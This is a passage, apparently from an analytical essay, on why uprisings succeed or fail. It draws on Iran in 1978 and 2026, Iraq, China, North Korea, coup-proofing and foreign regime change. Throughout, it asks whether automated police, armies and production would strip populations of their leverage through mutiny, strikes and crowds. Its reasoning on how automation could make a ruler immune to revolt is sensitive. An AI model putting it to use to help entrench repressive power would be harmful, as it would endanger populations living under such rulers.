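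These figures don't separate the effects of strikes, crowds and soldiers' reluctance, because most large campaigns involve more than one. Comparing two revolts in Iran, 47 years apart, makes it easier to see what each factor contributes.

### The oil strike of 1978

Protests against Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi grew throughout 1978. On 8 September troops fired on a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square and killed scores of people. Most of the army kept obeying orders for months afterwards.

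The army could not keep oil production going once the workers turned to strikes. Iran had been producing nearly six million barrels a day, and oil paid for most of the government's budget. The workers went on strike in October. In November the Shah appointed a military government, which sent troops to the oilfields and forced many strikers back to work. Output partly recovered, but in December the workers walked out again. By the end of the year exports had stopped, and Iran was not producing enough oil even for its own needs.

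The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979. On 11 February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and ordered their troops back to barracks, and the government he had left behind fell that day. Iran International, an opposition outlet based abroad, treats this declaration as the effective end of the regime. But by then the commanders had no ruler to defend, and the strike had cut off most of the state's income.

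### The crackdown of January 2026

The Islamic Republic that replaced the monarchy faced its own revolt after years of sanctions and economic mismanagement. *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in Hindustan Times, reports that by the end of 2025 the currency had lost 84 percent of its value against the dollar and food prices had risen 72 percent. Protests began in late December and reached all 31 provinces. On 6 January Reza Pahlavi, the Shah's exiled son, called for a nationwide mobilization at 8 p.m. on 8 and 9 January. Announcing a time helps people who will act only if others do, but it also let the security forces know when to be ready.

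Former members of the Revolutionary Guard, the regime's strongest military force, described a four-stage protocol for unrest. In the fourth stage, the authorities block communications, allow the use of military weapons and put the Guard in charge. Iran's leaders had previously avoided using this stage on a wide scale, but this time they used it widely.

The crowds made progress for a few hours on 8 January. Demonstrators in Tehran kept advancing while police fired plastic pellets, and protesters in Zarrinshahr, a town of 55,000, got into the governor's headquarters. Then mobile phones stopped working, and security forces in many cities opened fire at about the same time. In some places they used snipers on rooftops and heavy machine guns on pickup trucks. Witnesses quoted in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) describe shoot-to-kill orders that evening and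 say that the Guard and the Basij, its paramilitary force, did most of the killing over the two days.

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of almost twelve. The government gave its only total on 21 January, according to Gulf News' *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say* (2026). It later published a list of names, which NIAC's *A Name-Based Reckoning* describes as a departure from earlier crackdowns. HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* gives the most detailed independent count. HRANA, a US-based news agency, verifies deaths through activists inside Iran, and Gulf News notes that its figures were accurate in earlier unrest.

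The higher estimates are harder to check. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* extrapolates from the state's habit of underreporting executions. The Jerusalem Post describes a hospital-based count that a German-Iranian doctor shared with Time magazine, and reports that specialists warned against over-interpreting it. The Standard's *Iran opposition outlet claims over 36000 killed in January 8 9 crackdown* traces the highest figure to unnamed officials who described internal reports.

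| Source of the estimate | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Official total, with 3,038 names published |
| HRANA | 7,007 | Documented cases, with 11,744 more under review |
| Iran Human Rights | About 25,000 | Assumes officials underreport protest deaths as they do executions |
| Doctor's count given to Time | 30,304 | Hospital records |
| Iran International | Over 36,500 | Reported internal documents of the Revolutionary Guard |

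A United Nations fact-finding mission could not establish a total but had strong grounds to believe that it was significantly higher than the government's figure, according to *UN* (2026), the Center for Human Rights in Iran's summary of the mission's report. Around 7,000 is a well-supported minimum. The true number may be several times that, but nobody outside Iran has been able to verify the figures near 30,000.

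Iran's regime was still in power in late November 2026, even though American and Israeli strikes had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February. It shut down the internet for nearly five months. By September it had executed at least 29 men over the protests, five of them in public, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). By mid-November it had executed at least 39, and at least 121 detainees were under sentence of death, according to Iran Human Rights figures reported in Infobae's *Estados Unidos acusó al régimen de Irán de usar las condenas* (2026).

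People have nevertheless started protesting again. *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), an article hostile to the regime, reports that demonstrations have averaged about 80 a month since a ceasefire in April and reached 130 in September. In November the authorities launched an AI platform, run through mosques and the Basij, that maps neighbourhoods and identifies influential residents. Officials present it as a way to deliver social services, but analysts quoted in the article expect the Basij to use it to find opponents.

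### Why the two revolts ended differently

The most visible difference is that the Shah relied heavily on conscripts to do the shooting, while the Islamic Republic used the Guard and the Basij, which exist to defend the regime. They fired on 8 January and again on the 9th, whereas in Petrograd a night to think had led the troops to mutiny.

The revolt of 1978 also lasted much longer. Soldiers had a year to hear from relatives, clergy and strikers, whereas the main confrontation in 2026 lasted two nights, when almost nobody could communicate. The researcher Emadeddin Baghi later counted fewer than 3,000 dead in the whole revolution of 1978 and 1979. Even HRANA's figure for 2026 is more than twice that.

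Strikes seem to have put less pressure on the state in 2026. ABC News reports in *1 month after Iran regime's deadliest crackdown, the death toll mounts* that Mohammad Ali Saedinia closed every branch of his well-known confectionery chain to support the protests. State-affiliated media later published a letter he allegedly signed, which ABC News cites as an example of a forced confession. Closed shops cost a government some tax revenue, but they do not cut off its main income the way the oil workers' strike did in 1978.

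Humans carried out the killings in January, so a ruler does not need machines to put down a nationwide revolt. Automation would make more difference to a ruler who has no Basij and has to send conscripts against their own neighbours. It would give him forces that obey orders to shoot at least as reliably as the Basij, without the decades it takes to build such an organisation.

### Which of the three ways would still work

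The table applies the link test to a regime that has automated only its police and army and to one that has also automated its economy.

| How the crowd exerts pressure | Machine forces, human workers | Fully automated regime |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers become unwilling to shoot | Narrowed to operators and commanders | Closed if only the ruler can stop the machines |
| Workers strike | Open | Closed |
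| The crowd overwhelms the forces present | Open, but much harder | Open, but much harder |

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the soldiers' reluctance, but opponents could still appeal to the people who operate the machines. In Serbia in 2000, activists and opposition leaders held ten days of quiet meetings with police and military leaders before a major protest and assured them that they would be safe if President Slobodan Milošević fell. Truthdig reports that almost all units then stood aside. If the forces were machines, opponents would have fewer people to persuade, but the regime could isolate those people and might keep their identities secret.

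A regime with robot police is still exposed to strikes if it needs skilled human workers. The robots can arrest strikers or guard a refinery, and fear may drive some people back to work, as it did in Iran in November 1978. But skilled workers can walk out again, work slowly or do the job badly.

That exposure may end well before the whole economy is automated, because a regime can survive a general strike if machines produce enough to keep its forces running. Let c be the share of normal output that the regime needs for this, a the share that machines can produce while every worker is on strike, and R the regime's reserves, measured as a share of a year's output. If a is at least as large as c, the strike cannot stop the regime from using force. Otherwise its reserves last for

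R / (c − a)

years. Suppose c is 10 percent and R is 2 percent. With no automation, the reserves last about ten weeks. If machines can produce 5 percent of normal output, they last nearly five months, and at 8 percent they last a year. Strikers have to eat too, so if their savings last three months, the regime will outlast them once machines produce only a few percent of normal output. What matters most is which industries a ruler automates. In a country like Iran in 1978, he might need to replace only the oil workers and those who keep his forces supplied.

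The third way, overwhelming the forces present, depends less on the size of a crowd than on how many casualties it will accept. Suppose 200 guards each shoot two people a minute. In the first minute they would hit 400 people, less than 1 percent of a crowd of 50,000, but most crowds would scatter long before the guards ran out of ammunition. Crowds that stormed palaces usually faced guards who hesitated, were badly outnumbered or had no orders to shoot. Machines would not hesitate, and if they were cheap enough, a ruler could station them in towns like Zarrinshahr, where there are too few human forces.

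### Whether the time for revolution is running out

Some writers on AI conclude that populations will soon lose the ability to overthrow their rulers. In 1989, East Germany's forces had far more weapons than the demonstrators but did not use them against the large crowds. AI-run forces would not hold back in this way. And once machines do the work, a general strike would not hurt the ruler. People who want to remove a dictator would therefore have to do so before both changes are complete.

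The argument is sound if both coercion and production are automated and the machines obey only the ruler. If coercion is automated first, workers keep their leverage for a time. If production is automated first, strikes lose their effect, but the ruler still depends on soldiers who can refuse orders. The deadline therefore depends on whichever change comes later, and robots are still a long way from running an economy.

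One reply is that populations can use drones and AI too, which von Knebel's forecast about non-state groups supports. Iranian protesters in January had slingshots and air compressors converted to hurl rocks. Armed drones would have let them attack command posts and power supplies, which matter more to a machine army than to a human one. But the state usually has more factories and money, and it can jam or shut down communications. Some people in the larger Iranian cities got around the internet shutdown with Starlink satellite terminals, which had to come from abroad. Rebels would probably also need to get their drones from foreign suppliers or from captured factories and depots. Technology could therefore make sabotage easier without making it much easier to take and hold a capital.

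A massacre on this scale can terrify a country without noticeably shrinking its workforce. Iran has about 90 million people, so even the highest estimate of January's death toll is roughly 0.04 percent of the population. Another reply, that a regime that kills on this scale destroys what it lives on, is therefore not well supported in its simplest form.

The indirect damage may be larger. People who hate the regime may emigrate or do as little work as they can, and five months without normal internet access disrupts many businesses. In March 2026 Iran International argued that the killings had destroyed the regime's legitimacy and that a state that rules by force alone is usually more vulnerable. The return of protest fits that view, but eight months later the regime had not fallen. The damage matters only while the ruler needs the population's work. In a fully automated regime he could kill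 far more people without reducing his income.

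## Regimes that survived defeat or famine because their forces held

Iran's rulers survived January 2026 because the Guard and the Basij kept shooting. If a regime's survival usually depends on the loyalty of its coercive core, other rulers who kept that loyalty should have survived disasters as bad as those that ended the Russian and Argentine regimes. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after a crushing defeat in 1991, and Mao Zedong and Kim Jong Il stayed in power through famines that each killed at least 1% of their people.

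### Iraq after the defeat in Kuwait

Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove his army out in February 1991. During the bombing, President George H. W. Bush urged Iraqis to take "matters into their own hands" (Al Arabiya, *Dogs ravaged dead bodies*, 2015). Around Basra, soldiers returning from Kuwait turned on the regime, and much of the largely Shi'a population joined them. The revolt spread north along the highways at slightly more than 100 kilometres a day and reached Karbala, south of Baghdad, in six days, according to RAND analyst Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999). Kurds rose in the north. By the usual count, the government lost control of 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces. On 16 March, the CIA wrote of Saddam that "time is not on his side", in a secret report quoted in *Waiting for the Anti-Saddam Revolt*.

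Iraq had the kind of mutiny that had brought down Nicholas II, but only in the regular army. The Republican Guard, a separate army that Saddam had built up to protect his rule, did not join the mutiny. Its Baghdad Division seems to have stayed in or near the capital throughout the ground war. Coalition intelligence counted two Guard brigades in the city in January, and possibly two more, along with a mechanized division that was still forming. Coalition aircraft do not appear to have attacked any of them. The police also stayed at their posts, and the regime kept handing out food. Baghdad, a city of about four million, remained quiet.

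The government then retook the other cities, partly with helicopters that the coalition had allowed it to fly. At ceasefire talks on 3 March, an Iraqi general told the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, that his side needed helicopters to carry officials because roads and bridges were out. Schwarzkopf agreed on condition that they kept away from coalition troops, according to a transcript quoted by the Washington Post (1992). He later argued that grounding them would have made little difference, because 24 Iraqi divisions had never entered the war zone and still had their tanks and artillery. The military history site Weapons and Warfare calls this a little disingenuous, since tanks could not leave the causeways in the southern marshes. That objection is fair for the marshes, but the government relied heavily on tanks and artillery in Basra, Karbala and Najaf.

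Washington refused to help the rebels because it feared another Iranian revolution. The rebels were also in a weak position to win alone. MERIP's *Why the Uprisings Failed* (1992) calls the organised opposition "totally unprepared", and Bengio's *Baghdad Between Shi'a and Kurds* (1992) finds that the two rebel populations shared little except hatred of the government. Rebels also killed captured security men and officials' families. Quinlivan thinks this may have rallied people who could expect the same treatment to the regime.

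Human Rights Watch's *Endless Torment* (1992) reports that loyalist forces killed thousands of unarmed civilians while retaking the cities and afterwards. Unverified estimates of the total dead mostly range from about 30,000 to 100,000. The coalition protected a Kurdish zone from April 1991, and Saddam withdrew his forces and officials from most of the Kurdish region that autumn.

### China's famine, 1959 to 1961

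In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. The Communist Party merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants into steelmaking and construction. Local officials reported grain that did not exist, and the state based its share of the harvest on those reports. Estimates of the deaths from the resulting famine start at around 15 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million or more. China had about 650 million people, so the famine killed between 2 and 7 percent of them.

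The defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, had an early chance to turn the army's leadership against Mao. During a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, he sent Mao a private letter criticizing the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter and treated it as an attack. He told the meeting that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one, but that he thought the army would follow him instead. The army did follow Mao, and none of the other marshals publicly took Peng's side. By September, Mao had replaced Peng with Lin Biao.

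Peng had written a letter, not organized a coup, so Lushan shows only that his fellow commanders would not risk their careers to defend him. As a result of Lushan, the party punished more than three million members and officials as "right opportunists", and those who remained had good reason to keep reporting fine harvests. The party also revived some of its policies that it had been easing before Lushan, and the famine was worst in 1960.

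Soldiers had more reason than their commanders to waver, because most came from villages. Internal army bulletins from 1961, which Tibetan guerrillas captured, record officers' worries about men whose relatives had starved. But the state fed soldiers before peasants, and every unit had a political commissar and party members who reported on the men's mood. A soldier with a starving family could desert or complain, but unlike Petrograd's mutineers in 1917, he had no parliament or rival headquarters to turn to.

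The party eventually retreated from the policy without removing Mao, the man responsible. From the winter of 1960 it gave peasants back their private plots, and in 1961 it let communes close their canteens and began buying millions of tonnes of grain abroad. At a conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962, the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, blamed the disaster largely on human error, and Mao made a limited self-criticism. Mao later took revenge on Liu, who died in custody in 1969, and on Peng, who died in 1974 after years of imprisonment and beatings.

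### North Korea's famine in the 1990s

Kim Jong Il inherited the policy mistake behind North Korea's food shortage when he succeeded his father in 1994. When Japan ruled Korea, the north was industrial and the south grew much of the food. After the Korean War, the northern government nevertheless tried to make the country self-sufficient in food. Noland (2024) calls this strategy economically irrational, though he finds the goal of food security understandable. The farms came to depend on fertilizer and fuel that the country could not pay for once Soviet support ended. Floods in 1995 made the shortage worse.

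*Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) puts the deaths from North Korea's famine at "upwards of a million". Other estimates range from about 240,000 to 3.5 million in a population of some 22 million, and demographers' figures are mostly at or below one million. In 1997 a team of American officials and outside experts predicted that the regime would collapse within five years.

Kim gave the people he needed priority for food. The state already classified families as "core", "wavering" or "hostile" according to their ancestors' conduct. Core families were more likely to live in Pyongyang, where rations were sometimes double those in the provinces. Researchers and aid workers think that starvation was worst in about 35 rural counties that the regime closed to the World Food Programme, and they suspect that many political exiles lived there. The army ran its own economy, which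 took priority over the civilian economy for national resources. Even so, many ordinary soldiers went hungry, so this priority helped officers and security police more than the ranks.

This did not secure complete loyalty. Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* mentions reports of an attempted military coup and of assassination attempts against Kim. One often-repeated account describes a coup plot in the Sixth Corps, which was based in the hungry northeast. The regime disbanded the corps in the mid-1990s, but it may have done so over corruption.

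When North Korea's ration system failed, families survived by trading in informal markets, and the authorities mostly let them. The markets fed people the state could not, and probably reduced the pressure to revolt. But they also made people less dependent on the regime. Border guards took bribes, and smugglers brought in films from South Korea showing how much better people lived there. Byman and Lind, who quote the historian Andrei Lankov's remark that "North Korea's starving farmers did not rebel. They just died," thought observers exaggerated the danger to the regime, because a dissatisfied population still had no organization of its own.

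### How rulers keep their core

Quinlivan uses "coup-proofing" for the measures a regime takes to prevent a military coup. In Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, he found that rulers gave critical posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to them, built a second army alongside the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and each other. They spent heavily on these measures and trained their regular officers well.

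Training the officers he fears can help protect a ruler. A skilled officer can see how much force he would need to beat the second army, so he tries to recruit more units. Each unit he adds makes discovery more likely, as in the twenty-person plot.

Saddam learned the value of rival security agencies in 1973, when Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, almost succeeded in a coup. Iraq's agencies multiplied after that, and one of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the army.

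Guilt also binds security men to a regime. Those who have tortured and killed cannot simply change sides, because the other side may not take them. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of them survived.

| Means of control | Iraq | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Saddam's relatives, tribe and home town | Party veterans of the civil war | Kim's relatives and descendants of his father's guerrillas |
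| Privilege | Pay, promotion and better weapons | Grain before the peasants | Food, housing and imported goods |
| Shared guilt | Torture and massacres | Seizing grain and punishing critics | Prison camps |
| Surveillance | Several rival agencies | Commissars and party cells in each unit | Several agencies reporting to Kim separately |
| Relief in the crisis | Food for Baghdad | Private plots and imported grain | Markets and foreign aid |

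The core of China's regime owed more to a shared war than to a ruler's family. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that such wars are why regimes born in violent revolution last so long. A new revolutionary government attacks powerful interests, which fight back at home or from abroad. If the government survives, it comes out of the fighting with a united leadership and a loyal army, and it has usually destroyed the churches, landowners or old officer corps that opponents could have gathered around.

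Democracy Paradox (2022) quotes their description of these same regimes as "the most reckless". Stalin and Mao both caused famines and kept power. On this account, recklessness and durability have a common source, because provoking enemies hardens the regime. That counts against the expectation that bad decisions will bring down bad regimes.

### The cost on the battlefield

Measures that protect a ruler from his officers tend to make his army worse at fighting. One such measure is a second army, which gets the best equipment, makes up most of the reserve and answers to separate commanders. Iraq's chief of staff later claimed that the Republican Guard, the country's second army, had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

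Syria's allocation of its tanks badly hurt its attack on Israel in 1973. It had several hundred new Soviet T-62s but had given them to guard units and to divisions held in reserve. The divisions that led the attack, with surprise and a prepared plan, used older tanks. Most of the T-62s fought later, in desperate attempts to break through, and on the third day the guards seem to have lost much of their tank force in a single attack by two battalions. Egypt, by contrast, had put its T-62s in the brigades that led its assault across the Suez Canal.

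A ruler who coup-proofs his army is therefore more likely to lose a war, but also more likely to stay in power afterwards. If his forces were automated, he might be able to send his best units to the front without worrying that they would come back and overthrow him. But he would need to trust whoever directed them. If he did not, he would probably divide control of them among rivals or keep the best machines near his palace, and his army would have the same weakness as Syria's.

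### What machines would add

A core of loyal human forces has already done most of what a ruler might want from machines. In Iraq, such forces retook rebellious cities, and in China they guarded granaries against starving peasants. Automation would matter most to rulers who lack such a core, as in Iran.

It would also remove a limit on numbers. Quinlivan calculates how many security men a trusted minority can provide. If the group makes up a share g of the population and men aged 20 to 39 make up a share m, the most it can supply per 1,000 inhabitants is

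1,000 × g × m.

Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which President Hafez al-Asad belonged, were 12 percent of the population, and young men were 11.4 percent of all Syrians. At that rate, putting every young Alawite man in uniform would have given the regime 13.7 men per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order in a serious internal conflict may take 20 per 1,000 people, as it did in Northern Ireland.

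Saddam's own tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraqis. With 13.9 percent of the population in the right age group, the tribe could supply only 0.14 men per 1,000 Iraqis. To reach 20 per 1,000 from the tribe alone, each man would have had to do the work of more than 140. That ratio is no longer absurd, since one operator has controlled more than 200 drones in a demonstration, but policing a city requires far more than flying drones over it.

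Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard grew from one brigade in 1980 to 28 by the end of the decade. His home town could not supply nearly enough men, so he recruited from other communities and drafted students. After the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard to protect him from threats that included the regular Republican Guard. A ruler with automated forces could keep the group he had to trust small, however large those forces became.

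A ruler who relies on a small group of relatives is still not entirely safe. In 1984, while President Asad was recovering from a serious illness, his brother Rifaat used four guard brigades to challenge him in Damascus. Loyal units faced Rifaat's men for a month before Rifaat backed down. Asad survived because Rifaat would have had to fight those units in the streets to take the capital. If Rifaat had held the codes to an automated army, he might not have needed to move any brigades.

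The remaining operators might also be harder to keep loyal than the old guards. A ruler could pay them lavishly, since they would be few and the machines would need no privileges. But a Guard soldier in Karbala knew that the rebels might kill him if they won. An operator whom nobody outside the control room can identify has less to fear from a change of government, so his part in the repression would be a weaker reason to stay loyal.

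### How much the survivors prove

Iraq, China and North Korea are selected cases, and they had more in common than a loyal core. In the crises they survived, none of them faced a foreign army trying to take the capital. The coalition chose not to march on Baghdad in 1991, and when American forces did so in 2003, the regime fell. North Korea also had outside help. China sent it oil and food, and by Byman and Lind's account, North Korea extracted more than $6 billion in aid from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States from the late 1990s. Its neighbours feared the chaos that a collapse would cause. Foreign support is not essential, however, since Mao was quarrelling with the Soviet Union by 1960 and had no such patron.

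Ethiopia's imperial government also faced a famine, but it lost the loyalty of its soldiers. The 1973 famine in the north killed somewhere between 40,000 and 200,000 people, a much smaller share of the population than died in China. Early the next year soldiers mutinied over pay, food and water. The mutinies spread, and the officers who emerged as leaders arrested the emperor's ministers and then, in September 1974, deposed Haile Selassie. Comparing two countries cannot settle the question, but it suggests that a regime's survival depends less on how many people die than on whether its soldiers stay loyal.

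Revolutionary origins do not guarantee survival either. Levitsky and Way include a chapter on radical regimes that collapsed early, among them the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919. War strengthens some revolutionary governments but destroys others, as in Cambodia, where a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. Looking only at the survivors would therefore overstate how much a regime gains by provoking its neighbours.

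Coup-proofing may deserve less credit than its reputation suggests. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that it ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time, but that the risk of a coup stays high however long they last. Byman and Lind argue that only a strong regime can build rival agencies and a second army. These measures may therefore partly be signs of strength rather than causes of it.

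Hindsight can make a ruler look secure and his core forces look loyal, so an analyst should judge those forces before the crisis, by who commands them, where they are stationed and whether they get food first. Saddam Hussein's core forces would have scored well on all three in December 1990. So would Kim Jong Il's in 1997, when experts watching his economy expected him to fall within five years.

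## Foreign conquest and imposed regime change

Saddam Hussein's guards saved him in 1991, but in 2003 an American invasion ended his regime within three weeks, without a coup or an uprising. Conquest doesn't require disloyalty inside the regime, so automated coercion seems less likely to close this route than any other.

### How often outside powers remove governments

In foreign-imposed regime change, one state removes another's leader or political system, openly or in secret. Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke counted 95 open and 25 secret successes between 1816 and 2000. They also found 32 secret attempts that failed, so 44 percent of the secret attempts succeeded. Hashimoto notes in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (2017), a review of their work, that they did not list failed open attempts because they presumed there were too many. Their data therefore don't show how often open attempts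 succeeded, though Hashimoto thinks it reasonable to guess that most attempts of both kinds failed.

The counts include interventions in peacetime, so they don't show how often a victor removes the government it has defeated. Victors have often had the opportunity to do so. *To Dictate the Peace*, a University of Maryland dissertation, covers 137 military occupations that followed interstate wars from 1815 to 2003. But an occupier may leave the local government in place, and foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 falls from power in Svolik's data on authoritarian leaders.

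States now rarely disappear. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that 66 of the 207 states that existed at some point after 1816 had lost their independence, 50 of them by force. Almost all of the violent cases happened before the end of the Second World War. Iraq's later annexation of Kuwait lasted only seven months. Fazal argues that since 1945 a norm against conquest has led powerful states to replace governments they dislike instead of annexing their territory.

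### When victors choose to do it

Replacing an enemy's government can stop it from rebuilding its army and attacking again. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) studied peace after wars between 1914 and 2001 and found that it lasted longer when the victor had imposed a new regime. The benefit faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

Downes and O'Rourke, by contrast, found that imposed regime change generally fails to improve relations between the two states, and that merely installing a new leader leads to more military disputes. Hashimoto, who worked on the more favourable study, *Ensuring Peace*, objects that the estimated increases are small, at most about two percentage points a year, and that many of the results are fragile. *Ensuring Peace* also looks only at states that have just fought a war, whereas Downes and O'Rourke include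 interventions against countries that were at peace. A ruler who has started and lost a war may therefore be in more danger than one who is just unpopular abroad, because his enemy has more to gain from removing him.

The victor's own political system also affects whether it replaces a defeated government. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argue that a leader who needs only a few supporters can reward them with captured land and wealth. A democratic leader needs too many supporters for that and fights mainly over policy, so he has more reason to replace a hostile government with a cooperative one. Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs later argued that a dictator can often serve a foreign patron better than an elected leader can, because a dictator does not have to win over voters.

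Poor or weak states are the most vulnerable to imposed regime change and the least likely to become democratic after it, according to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center.

### Uganda in 1979 and Iraq in 2003

Idi Amin, Uganda's military dictator, sent troops into north-western Tanzania in late October 1978 and announced that he had annexed a strip of land there. Historians disagree about why, but he may have wanted to distract a restless army or chase mutineers across the border. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, told his people that they had the ability, the reason and the will to beat Amin.

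Tanzania recovered its own territory and then crossed into Uganda in January 1979 with the help of Ugandan exiles. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, sent troops to support Amin, but the Tanzanians defeated them in March. Many of Amin's soldiers fled rather than fight. Kampala, the capital, fell on 11 April. Amin went abroad, and a government of exiles took over.

In 2003, Saddam misjudged what his enemy would do. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured documents and interviewed Iraqi commanders for the US military, reported in 2006 that Saddam expected France and Russia to restrain Washington. He also doubted that the Americans would advance all the way to Baghdad, and he worried more about another uprising like that of 1991. He left important bridges standing, partly in case he needed to move troops against rebels, and the invaders were able to use them. Saddam's intelligence services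 were too afraid to give him realistic news, according to Chkhaidze (2026) in *After Khamenei and Maduro, Putin knows he could be next*.

The invasion began on 20 March, and American forces controlled central Baghdad by 9 April. Saddam escaped, but American soldiers found him in December. The occupation authority dissolved the army, the Republican Guard and the intelligence services in May, and a long insurgency followed. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes this as typical of the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, where the regime was easy to remove but hard to replace.

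The steps are the same in both cases. The ruler provokes or misjudges an enemy that is willing and strong enough to invade. The enemy defeats his army, occupies his capital, and then decides who governs.

### Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, more than 150 American aircraft entered Venezuelan airspace, bombed targets in and around Caracas, and took President Nicolás Maduro out of the country (Washington Hispanic's *Figuras chavistas levantan la voz contra el 'delcysmo'*). The United States had charged him with drug trafficking and "narco-terrorism". It did not occupy Caracas or hand power to the opposition, although the State Department had called the opposition's candidate the rightful winner of the 2024 election.

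Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with American support. Their party, founded by Maduro's predecessor Hugo Chávez, stayed in power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026), Rodríguez has dismissed some Maduro loyalists but kept the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, who arguably controls the party's civilian militias. She replaced the defence minister with General Gustavo González López, a former military intelligence chief accused of grave human rights abuses.

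The security forces therefore survived almost intact and gained a new patron. Maduro had reportedly kept the armed forces loyal by letting officers profit from drugs, gold and extortion. In June, the same forces supported an American strike that killed the leader of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the United States classes as terrorist. By August, the chaos that some observers had predicted if Maduro were removed by force had not come.

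Rodríguez was still governing on 1 December, when she presented a recovery plan to parliament with the senior American diplomat in Caracas present (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan*, 2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado had returned from exile on 25 October and wanted an election in 2027. American officials had indicated that one could be held in late 2027 or early 2028 (Seelke, *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*).

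Whether the regime survived depends on what one counts as the regime. The party, its militias and most of its senior figures remained. But Rodríguez had opened the oil industry to American companies, and Washington controlled the accounts that received the money from oil sales. On 18 November the two countries resumed the military cooperation that Chávez had ended in 2005. Elías Jaua, a former vice president under Chávez, told the Spanish news agency EFE that the country was under the "tutelage" of the power that had attacked it. So far this is leader removal, because the same group still governs by much the same rules at home. It would become a regime collapse if the party lost an election and accepted the result.

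### Tehran, February 2026

On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Chkhaidze writes that Khamenei had deepened cooperation with Russia and China because he believed this would deter attacks. In Treisman's terms, this was a mistake of information.

Senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba Khamenei as his successor on 8 March. He has not appeared in public since, and his statements come only in writing. Iran International reported that month that the Revolutionary Guard had pushed the succession through outside the normal legal process. It also described disrupted command, men absent from their bases and diplomats seeking asylum, and argued that Iran was following the classic pattern of a collapsing regime.

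The regime was still in place nine months later. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes six men who made the main decisions in November, including the Guard's commander, Ahmad Vahidi, and President Masoud Pezeshkian. Four of the six were generals or former Guard commanders. The German scholar Reinhard Schulze also names six men, but leaves out the president and the foreign minister and includes the head of the judiciary and Hossein Taeb, who leads the Basij (Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?*). Schulze presents his list as an assessment of informal power, not as proof that the six form a committee. In both accounts, power has moved towards the security forces.

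Mojtaba Khamenei's role is unclear. Pezeshkian said in early August that communicating with him was "very difficult at the moment", but in September he described a meeting lasting more than seven hours (ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*). The constitution still requires the supreme leader to confirm the security council's decisions (Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*), so the men in charge need documents in his name whether or not he writes them.

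The regime's core security forces wavered only briefly, if at all. Taeb's Basij held nightly rallies in public squares, gave rifles to loyalists and trained them to shoot. He also oversaw nearly 700 executions during the year. The foreign attack strengthened patriotic feeling, which may have helped the regime against its domestic opponents, at least for a time.

### What the raids left out

| Step | Uganda, 1979 | Iraq, 2003 | Venezuela, 2026 | Iran, 2026 | Verdict with machine forces |
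|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and willing enemy | Tanzania | United States and allies | United States | United States and Israel | Open |
| Enemy destroys or scatters the army | Yes | Yes | No | No | Open, at a higher cost |
| Enemy occupies the capital | Yes | Yes | No | No | Open |
| Leader loses power | Fled | Fled, later captured | Captured | Killed | Open |
| Another group takes over | Yes | Yes | No | No | Open, if the victor wants it |

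Neither operation in 2026 put a foreign army in the capital, and in both countries the existing security forces helped install the next leader or kept working for that leader. Two cases are too few to establish a rule. Libya is a partial exception because NATO aircraft helped end Qaddafi's regime in 2011 without a large foreign army, although Libyan rebels did the fighting on the ground. If machine police had crushed those rebels at the start, NATO would have needed to send troops.

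Automation could make a regime more vulnerable to the loss of its leader. Iran's forces have a devolved chain of command, so commanders could keep firing missiles after a strike had killed their superiors. A ruler who fears his commanders might instead make automated forces obey him alone. If an enemy then killed him, no one could direct them. He can guard against this by naming a successor to take over the controls when he dies, but the successor would have a motive to kill him and the means to rule afterwards. If the ruler were hidden, like Mojtaba Khamenei, whoever held his codes could issue orders in his name without anyone noticing.

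### Machines that do not surrender

Wars usually end before one side has destroyed the other, because people decide to stop. Soldiers run away, as in Uganda, or a government surrenders. One could object that conquest therefore also depends on human will, and that automation might close this route after all, because a machine army would neither run away nor surrender.

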